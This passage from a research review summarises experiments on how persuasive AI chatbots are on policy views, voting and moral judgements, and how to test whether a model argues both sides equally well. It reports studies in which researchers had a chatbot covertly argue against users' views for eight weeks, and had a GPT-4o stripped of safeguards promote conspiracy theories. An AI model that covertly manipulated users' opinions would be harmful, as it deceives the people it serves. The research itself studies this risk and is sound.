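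During coaching, the debaters could talk with the AI system that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on participants' opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

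Making the AI slower and briefer removed its lead. In the ordinary condition, it wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited some AI systems to replies of about 50 words, sent after about 92 seconds, the lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits did not shorten the conversations, which still lasted more than six exchanges.

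It did cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well their partner had understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion.

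This is better evidence for the importance of claims than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers imposed the limit on some AI systems and not on others. But they changed length, speed and the number of claims at the same time, and fast, long messages may also have left participants less time to think of objections. Later claims also seem to add less than earlier ones. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, 25 extra claims should have added 7.5 points, but removing the limit added 4.2.

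Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might persuade people. Each claim may contribute a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the participant, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The data do not distinguish between these, so it is unclear whether participants reasoned quite well, by responding to the one argument relevant to them, or were just impressed by the length of the list.

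Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated ($r = 0.05$) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

In a separate experiment, an AI system was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Both asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

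### Campaign advertisements, and instructions that backfire

For an election campaign, the alternative to a chatbot is often an advertisement. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 Hackenburg study and on election experiments by Lin and colleagues, estimates that political advertising realistically shifts votes by less than one percentage point. That estimate is about votes for a candidate rather than opinions on a policy, so a direct test is more useful.

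In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2026, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video supporting lower tuition fees for immigrants without legal status, and others talked with one of four models. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. A video about the minimum wage failed to load, so the researchers used the result for a similar advertisement from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants. On that issue, the advertisement raised support by an estimated 5.9 percentage points, and the models raised it by 13.6.

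Even the weakest model, Grok 4, did better than the advertisements. The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Better models are a likely reason for the change. But the new study compared a video of at most a minute with a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote 614 words, so part of the advantage may come from more time and content.

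Chen and colleagues also copied word for word the fact-heavy instructions from the 2025 Hackenburg study and found no overall benefit. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of participants who agreed with it, compared with the control group and averaged over both issues.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
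| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points, so the small gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok could be due to chance. GPT-4.1's drop of 4.4 points is less likely to be, particularly since GPT-5 showed a similar drop in the second experiment.

In conversations from that second experiment, another model rated how prominent various strategies were. Explicit sources and numbers had no association with opinion change. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association. These suggestions may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems to agree.

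These results conflict with the Hackenburg studies less than they appear to. Rating how prominent sources and numbers are is different from counting claims, and the Hackenburg correlations compare whole experimental conditions, not individual conversations. Still, Chen and colleagues show that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, so anyone testing a new model should try several kinds of instruction before concluding that its persuasive ability is low.

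### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments showed an argument to people who had agreed to take part in a study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion without enforced exposure.

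An experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

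The effect of the open conversation is close to the 20.3 percentage points that Chen and colleagues found on tuition fees, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect is also unlikely to be much larger than the estimate. If the groups were equal in size and people's first and second ratings correlated at 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations, and even the top of that range is less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

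One explanation for the gap is low exposure. Most people use chatbots for other things, and the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already separated persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. If $p$ is the share of participants who received the argument and $e$ is its average effect on them, the average effect on the whole group is

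$$p \times e.$$

If the covert argument was as effective as the open conversation on the participants it reached, and had no effect on the others, then it reached a fraction $p = 0.034 / 0.36$ of participants, or about 9%.

Alternatively, the treatment may have been weak even for people who received it. A chatbot that must hide its purpose cannot give 37 claims in a row to someone asking about a household budget. The effect of its argument may also have faded by the final survey if the topic came up in the first few weeks, whereas the open conversation came at the end. To separate weak treatment from low exposure, researchers would need to know how often the policy came up and how much the chatbot argued when it did. They could then look only at people who raised the topic and compare those who used the covert chatbot with those who used the ordinary one.

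Survey experiments may also overstate the effect of a conversation, because of demand effects or because most of the immediate change later fades. Kalla concludes only that the experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. That could be true even if the experiments measure the effect of each conversation perfectly.

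Evidence from campaigns fits the low-exposure explanation best. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns in the American midterm elections experimenting with chatbots that text voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about 2 or 3 of every 1,000 voters targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. The advertising result is much weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation.

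Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it is hard to get people's attention and harder to change a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. On those figures, AI makes campaigning cheaper but does not fundamentally change it.

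### A judge has to pay attention

The judge in an AI debate has to read the arguments, so $p$ is close to 1 and low exposure offers no protection. The debaters also argue openly and at length, without the restrictions that may have weakened the covert chatbot. And because the judge gives a verdict straight away, it matters little whether the effect would fade within a few months. The survey experiments are therefore a better guide to the judge's situation than Kalla's covert condition.

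One-sided experiments may exaggerate how far a judge in a debate would move. Some participants may raise their ratings to please the researchers, but a judge who hears two models argue for opposite verdicts has no obvious equivalent reason to favor either. Judges also hear a reply from the other side. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory, which suggests that an opponent can undo some of a misleading argument's effect.

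Correcting inaccurate claims takes space. If an AI debater made 37 claims, as the unrestricted AI systems did in the 2026 Hackenburg study, and 30% were inaccurate, the opponent would have about 11 errors to find and explain. The judge might give the opponent no credit for finding them, since participants could barely tell accurate conversations from inaccurate ones. The judge might also treat any unanswered claim as conceded. Equal word limits would reduce this problem, because both debaters would have to choose their best points. But they would not make the judge hard to persuade, since AI systems with replies of about 50 words still moved opinion as far as the coached debaters did.

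## How AI advice and argument affect moral judgments

Much of the persuasion in the policy experiments seems to have come from information. A model can add less information to a moral dilemma because the experimenter usually supplies the facts, but it can still point out a consideration, describe the case differently or recommend an answer. Participants then say whether an act is right or wrong, rather than how strongly they support a policy.

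Researchers have studied AI's influence on moral judgments much less than its influence on political views. Noels and colleagues sort the persuasion experiments in their survey into public health, politics, e-commerce, misinformation and charity, with no category for moral judgments.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind. Each of 1,851 American participants read one answer and then judged one version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on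 it to a track with one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Some participants learned the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a moral adviser.

The advice affected judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it changed which view the majority held. A follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), gives the percentages: 63% of participants thought pushing the stranger was right when ChatGPT advised it, and 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the advice came from the supposed moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%.

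These gaps are between two groups that received opposite advice, so they combine the effects of advice in both directions. The analysis also included only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice probably paid more attention to it, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller.

Participants also seemed to underestimate the influence of the advice. When asked what they would have judged without it, their answers still differed according to the advice they had received, in both versions and with both advisers. If they had correctly discounted its influence, these answers would have been similar in both groups. Most participants (80%) also said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a gap of 38 percentage points requires only about 19% of participants,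 averaged over the two groups, to have changed their answer.

### What a change of judgement can mean

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. A participant might first think the seller should keep the promise, then read a model's advice to take the $300 and change their mind.

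The participant may have noticed a new consideration, such as what the seller could do with another $100. They may have adopted the answer because a confident adviser recommended it. Or their beliefs about the situation may have changed. The advice included the prediction that "your uncle will likely understand your decision". Someone who believes this may still think that breaking a promise is wrong when it hurts someone, but no longer expect the uncle to be hurt.

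The same change on the rating scale fits all of these explanations, so researchers need designs in which the explanations predict different results.

| Source of the change | Verdict without an argument | Argument without a verdict | New case with the same principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New consideration | Little change | Change | Change |
| Deference | Change | Little change | Little change |
| Different reading of the case | Little change | Change, if the argument redescribes the case | Little change |

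To test whether the advice changed how participants understood the situation, researchers could also ask them about the facts, such as how upset the uncle would be, before and after the advice. For the new case, they could replace the laptop with a concert ticket promised to a friend and remove the chatbot. Participants who had come to think that a better offer can justify breaking a promise should apply that idea to the ticket, while those who had merely followed the advice would have to judge the new case without it.

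Real results would be harder to interpret, because a participant may defer to a principle as well as to a verdict, and an argument for one side usually reveals which verdict its author favours. Few studies separate the explanations even partly. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues tested verdicts without arguments, but neither team tested arguments without verdicts.

### Verdicts without arguments

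For the 2025 paper, Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge experiment but removed the argument from half of the advice, leaving only the recommendation. They analysed answers from 1,269 people. The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
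| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Arguments did not make the advice more influential. Averaged over the two advisers, the gap was 50 points with an argument and 56.5 without. Given the group sizes, a rough 95% interval for the argument's effect runs from −16 to 3 points. Participants did rate advice with an argument as more plausible, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of an uncomfortable choice, then find reasons for having followed the advice.

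The trolley problem may be a poor test of how arguments affect moral judgments. Anyone who hears "sacrifice one to save five" can supply the main argument without help, so advice that gives only a verdict may prompt the same reasoning as advice with a full explanation. Arguments could matter more when the relevant consideration is harder to think of.

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with less extreme dilemmas. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas, and those given selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those given altruistic advice. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers named ChatGPT or a philosopher as the author.

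In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again with its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless during the trial. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People who tried the useless version rated the chatbot's quality far lower than the others did, but its later advice on the dilemma moved both groups about equally. The changes in judgment after selfish and altruistic advice differed by about 24 points. The effect on a typical dilemma is probably smaller, since the researchers chose two dilemmas on which the same advice had worked well in the first experiment.

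The third experiment, with 663 people, comes closest to testing directly whether people respond to the AI's arguments or simply defer to its advice. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to everyone. One group also received good reasons, another a neutral restatement of the dilemma of similar length, and a third absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved judgements about 7 points towards selfishness, and good reasons were not significantly more effective. Absurd reasons moved judgements about 7 points towards altruism.

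Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless they notice something obviously wrong with it. The finding about absurd reasons supports the claim that people notice obvious faults, because it shows that participants were reading the text. The claim that they otherwise defer is less secure. The published statistics imply that advice with good reasons moved judgements by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did (95% interval roughly −1 to 7), so the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The restatement of the laptop dilemma also ended with the chance to sell for $300, which could have drawn attention to the money.

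Participants who received good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but they did not change their answers significantly more, so self-reports would not settle what persuaded them. Landes and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes lasted.

### New cases and later judgements

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which an AI adviser made recommendations to military cadets, calls for experiments that give people repeated advice over several dilemmas, to find out whether they eventually adopt the adviser's moral outlook. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports such an experiment. In it, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with either a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, and gave their own judgement after each discussion.

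In half of the dilemmas, causing harm would produce the better overall result, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other half, it would not, and both outlooks reject it. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to calculate separate scores for the two inclinations. If a participant rejects harm in a share $r_c$ of the dilemmas where the outlooks agree and a share $r_i$ of those where they conflict, the utilitarian score $U$ and deontological score $D$ are

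$$U = r_c - r_i, \qquad D = \frac{r_i}{1-U}.$$

Someone who rejects harm in 8 of the 10 dilemmas where the outlooks agree and 4 of the 10 where they conflict has $U = 0.4$ and $D = 0.67$. If they then copy the deontological chatbot's "no" on two more dilemmas of each kind, $D$ rises to 1 and $U$ stays the same. A rise in $D$ could therefore reflect either a stronger commitment to moral rules or just following the chatbot's advice on four dilemmas.

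Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73. This makes it unlikely that participants were only being polite to the chatbot. But they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered particular answers instead of applying a principle.

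A second experiment, with 274 Americans, comes closer to testing transfer. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and restrictions on gun ownership. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The researchers estimated that the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores, which in turn lowered agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

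The researchers estimated these indirect effects by combining the chatbot's effect on the scores with the association between scores and policy opinions. They randomly assigned the chatbots but not the scores, so people with high deontological scores may have disliked the policies for other reasons. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings would be simpler. Also, every policy proposed a new measure, and people who had just discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that objected to harmful actions may have been more inclined to reject any proposal. A better test would include policies that a believer in moral rules should support.

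*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a smaller experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They rated the immorality of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating for scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people to whom it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

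Some of this movement could be regression to the mean, because the starting rating determined the direction of the argument. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones, even without persuasion. Ratings of the control scenarios, which participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot, did not change significantly. But the control scenarios included both high and low starting ratings, so opposite movements could have cancelled out. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most direct check would compare persuasive and neutral conversations about scenarios with the same starting rating.

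Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoers should be punished. The chatbot had a small overall effect on these ratings immediately afterwards and no detectable effect two weeks later. If people had become generally stricter or more lenient about a wrong, one might expect their views on punishment to change too, although some psychologists regard blame and punishment as separate judgements.

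### How people rate a model's moral reasoning

In other studies, people rate moral advice, but the researchers don't measure whether it changes their minds. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people, without knowing which were which. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger human comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

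These ratings measure which advice readers preferred, not which advice was right. Style may explain part of the preference, an objection that *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises to Aharoni and colleagues' results. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a later study comparing GPT-4 with Appiah, researchers gave the model an example of his writing to reduce differences in style.

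People's ratings of an adviser are also a poor guide to how much its advice influences them. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both about equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but still tended to move their judgements towards an AI system's advice.

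### Bias towards inaction, and the wording of the question

If people follow moral advice without weighing the reasons, any consistent bias in a model's recommendations could pass to its users. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models had a stronger omission bias, usually recommending doing nothing rather than acting.

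In a second experiment, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that all of the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when a change of wording reversed what "no" meant. People did not share this bias. For example, a family might ask "Should we keep him on life support?" or "Should we take him off life support?" A model that answers "no" to both has recommended opposite actions. A one-sentence recommendation changed many people's judgements in the bridge experiment, so the wording of the family's question could influence their decision.

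Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views do not stand, because the way the options were presented affected the results. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas also changed between versions, becoming more utilitarian. To find out which side of a dilemma a model favours, researchers therefore need to ask in several wordings, including one that reverses the meaning of "yes" and "no", and repeat the test for each new version.

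## Testing whether a model persuades equally well for either side

A model that favours one answer to a moral or policy question may also argue better for that answer. Its side asymmetry is the difference between how strongly it persuades people for a position and how strongly it persuades them against it. If one model argues both sides of a minimum wage debate and is better at arguing for an increase, that side will tend to win more often, whatever its merits. Researchers can check for this beforehand by testing how well the model argues each side in one-sided conversations.

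### A design with four groups

In a full test, researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. One group talks with a model that argues for raising the minimum wage, and another with a model that argues against it. Each of these has its own active control group. Let $F$ and $A$ be the average changes in agreement in the "for" and "against" groups, and $C_F$ and $C_A$ the changes in their control groups. The two persuasion effects are

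$$E_{\text{for}} = F - C_F, \qquad E_{\text{against}} = C_A - A,$$

and the side asymmetry is

$$S = E_{\text{for}} - E_{\text{against}}.$$

The order of subtraction differs so that a positive effect always means movement towards the model's side.

Suppose agreement rises by 7 points among people who hear arguments for the increase, falls by 5 among those who hear arguments against it, and rises by 1 in both control groups. Relative to the control groups, both effects are 6 points, so $S$ is zero. Without control groups, the team would compare 7 with 5 and report an asymmetry of 2 points. This is twice the 1-point drift in opinion, because a general drift adds to the apparent effect on one side and subtracts from it on the other.

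With random assignment, one control group would work as well as two separate groups half its size. Separate control groups are essential when different kinds of people hear the two sides, for example when every participant hears arguments against their own view.

If $S$ is not significantly different from zero, the model may still be unbalanced, since a small study can miss even a large asymmetry. To show balance, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large an asymmetry they could ignore, say 3 points, and then try to reject two hypotheses, that $S$ is 3 or more and that $S$ is −3 or less. They can reject both at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for $S$ lies entirely between −3 and 3. An interval from −1 to 2 meets this condition, but one from −2 to 5 is inconclusive even though it includes zero.

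### How many participants the test needs

Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. For one side, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{3^2} \approx 700.$$

The estimate of $S$ combines four group averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large. Detecting a 3-point difference between the sides therefore takes

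$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

people in each of the four groups. That is about 5,600 participants in total, compared with 1,400 for a test of one side.

Showing that a model is balanced takes slightly more people. If the true asymmetry is zero, an equivalence test with a 3-point margin needs about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true asymmetry is 1 point, which still counts as balanced under this margin, the test needs about 2,500 per group.

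Most published experiments with evidence on whether a model persuades better for one side were run for other purposes and differ from this design. Some have no control group, and in others participants' existing opinions determine which side they hear.

### Experiments on policies and candidates

Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people. Each model argued against the participant's existing view on the minimum wage or immigrants' tuition fees. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on the side it argued for, compared with the control group and averaged over both issues.

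| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

All four models were about twice as effective when they argued for the policy as against it, and supporting the policy is the more liberal position on both issues. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may be better at arguing for liberal positions, or that people with conservative views may be easier to persuade. They also suggest that the conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be unusual, or that the result may be specific to these two issues.

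The published standard errors suggest that most of the gap came from tuition fees. When Chen and colleagues combined Claude's results for the two sides of each issue, the standard error was 12.1 percentage points for tuition and only 1.4 for the minimum wage. Their method gives a larger standard error when the two results are further apart. These errors imply that Claude's effect on tuition was roughly 31 points when it argued for the policy and 7 when it argued against, compared with about 21 and 16 on the minimum wage. A general liberal leaning in the models would not explain why the gap was so much larger on one issue.

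Elections are a different test because both sides compete for the same votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterward, the two groups' candidate preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The study had no control group, so this figure is the sum of the two models' effects and does not show which model was more persuasive.

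Changes in voting intentions allow a rough comparison, and neither of two election experiments shows a clear advantage for one side. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris model raised the share of participants intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points and the pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a similar experiment before the 2025 Canadian election, a model supporting Mark Carney raised his share by 5.0 points. A model supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his by 7.2 points normally and by 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, an average of about 4.8.

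Lin and colleagues found a larger difference when 501 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Arguments for the measure moved its strong opponents by 14.8 points, compared with a control group that discussed cats and dogs. Arguments against it moved its strong supporters by 5.6 points. But there were only 99 strong opponents, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 19 points. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, different people heard the two sides.

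### Accuracy on the two sides

Lin and colleagues also checked the models' claims with an AI fact-checker that could search the web. On a scale from 0 to 100, claims by the pro-Trump model scored 22.5 points lower than claims by the pro-Harris model. Claims for the more conservative candidate also scored lower in Canada and Poland, by about 5 and 6 points. To test whether the American gap was specific to the system they used, the researchers had 12 other models reply to the opening messages of 400 participants. Every model was less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an average of 49 points.

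The fact-checker's scores partly reflect opinion. In the published referee reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked whether a statement that Trump had handled the pandemic effectively counts as a factual claim. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a passage praising Harris's transparency scored 0, partly because the fact-checker classed it as subjective and biased. However, the researchers also showed 80 of the ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and the average response to each rating was agreement.

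Accuracy did not predict persuasiveness in these experiments. The American models differed greatly in accuracy but had similar effects on voting intentions. In the ballot experiment, the two sides were similarly accurate, but the arguments for legalisation seemed more persuasive. A researcher who checks only whether a model is equally accurate on both sides could therefore miss a difference in persuasiveness, or expect one that does not exist.

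### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to an equivalence test. They included only people who rated the truth of their chosen theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned which side the model argued. This avoids the main weakness of Chen and colleagues' design, because similar people heard each side and everyone's rating had room to rise or fall.

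In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when arguing against it. In the second, the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The 95% intervals for the difference between the two sides were −1.0 to 4.0 in the first experiment and −3.6 to 1.7 in the second, where positive numbers favour the conspiracy theory. Neither experiment would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of 0.3 points (95% interval −1.5 to 2.2), which would pass.

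The experiments had no control group, so this result depends on there being no general drift in belief. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because similar earlier studies had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic. That is reasonable, but even a 1-point drift would change the estimated asymmetry by 2 points.

Arguments for two sides can also have the same average effect but move individual people by different amounts. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for the theory more often produced small changes. Two sides with the same average effect could therefore win over different numbers of people on a yes-or-no question.

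In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues added an instruction to give only accurate information. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when assigned to argue for one. Part of the change came from the roughly 15% of conversations where it was assigned to promote the theory but did not try to, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did as instructed, its effect was about 3 points smaller than when it argued against a theory (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

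Whether a model persuades equally well for either side therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the model itself. A model that is balanced when free to invent evidence may not stay balanced in a debate that forbids false claims.

### A spoken conversation about feminism

The models in the experiments above were instructed to persuade. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, instead told GPT-4o to hold a position if it was tenable. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud for about ten minutes with the model, which was assigned one of these two positions or none. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

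Compared with the control group, the model moved opinion by 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it was assigned that position, and by 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned that one. With no assigned position, it still moved opinion by 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The conversation without an assigned position provides a second baseline. Compared with it, telling the model to say "not far enough" moved opinion a further 0.59 points, and telling it to say "too far" moved opinion 0.75 points in the other direction. With this baseline, the asymmetry disappears and, if anything, reverses. One interpretation is that the instructions worked about equally well, but the model's default behaviour pulled opinion towards "not far enough" in every conversation.

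The transcripts fit this interpretation. Another model coded them, agreeing with a human coder about 92% of the time on a test sample. GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations where it said feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% where it said feminism had gone too far. On the "too far" side, it used cautious language more often (89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other conditions) and more often changed the subject when challenged (55%, compared with 21% to 27%). When participants disagreed with the "too far" position, the model responded to their initial reasons 24.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% on the other side.

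Participants rated the model about equally persuasive in all three conditions, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the asymmetry. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer. Participants may also have felt social pressure to express support for feminism.

### Room on the scale

Differences in how far opinion can move are the easiest cause of asymmetry to check. Suppose average agreement with a policy starts at 70 out of 100. A model arguing for the policy raises it by 5 points, and the same model arguing against the policy lowers it by 9. The model seems to be much better at arguing against the policy. But there were only 30 points of room above the starting average and 70 below it:

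| Direction | Movement | Room available | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 5 points | 30 points | 17% |
| Against | 9 points | 70 points | 13% |

Measured this way, the model is better at arguing for the policy. But dividing by the room left on the scale assumes that moving someone from 70 to 85 is as hard as moving them from 70 to 35, which may not be true. When the two measures conflict, researchers can't tell from the data which side the model argues better. They can avoid the problem by recruiting people near the middle, as Costello and colleagues did, but the result may not apply to people with firm opinions.

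Lack of room may also explain why AI appears better at weakening opinions than at strengthening them, since committed supporters can't move much further towards their own candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarises Lin and colleagues' main result as voters moving towards the candidate they liked less. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that the models were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising existing supporters. This difference could also mean that AI does little to strengthen attitudes.

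Lin and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to vote, and more than half gave the maximum answer of 100%. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain to vote, those who talked with the pro-Harris model ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the pro-Trump model. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, the corresponding differences in favor of the pro-Trump model were 4.0 and 0.8 points. So AI can strengthen people's intention to vote, but those who had already answered 100% could not report an increase.

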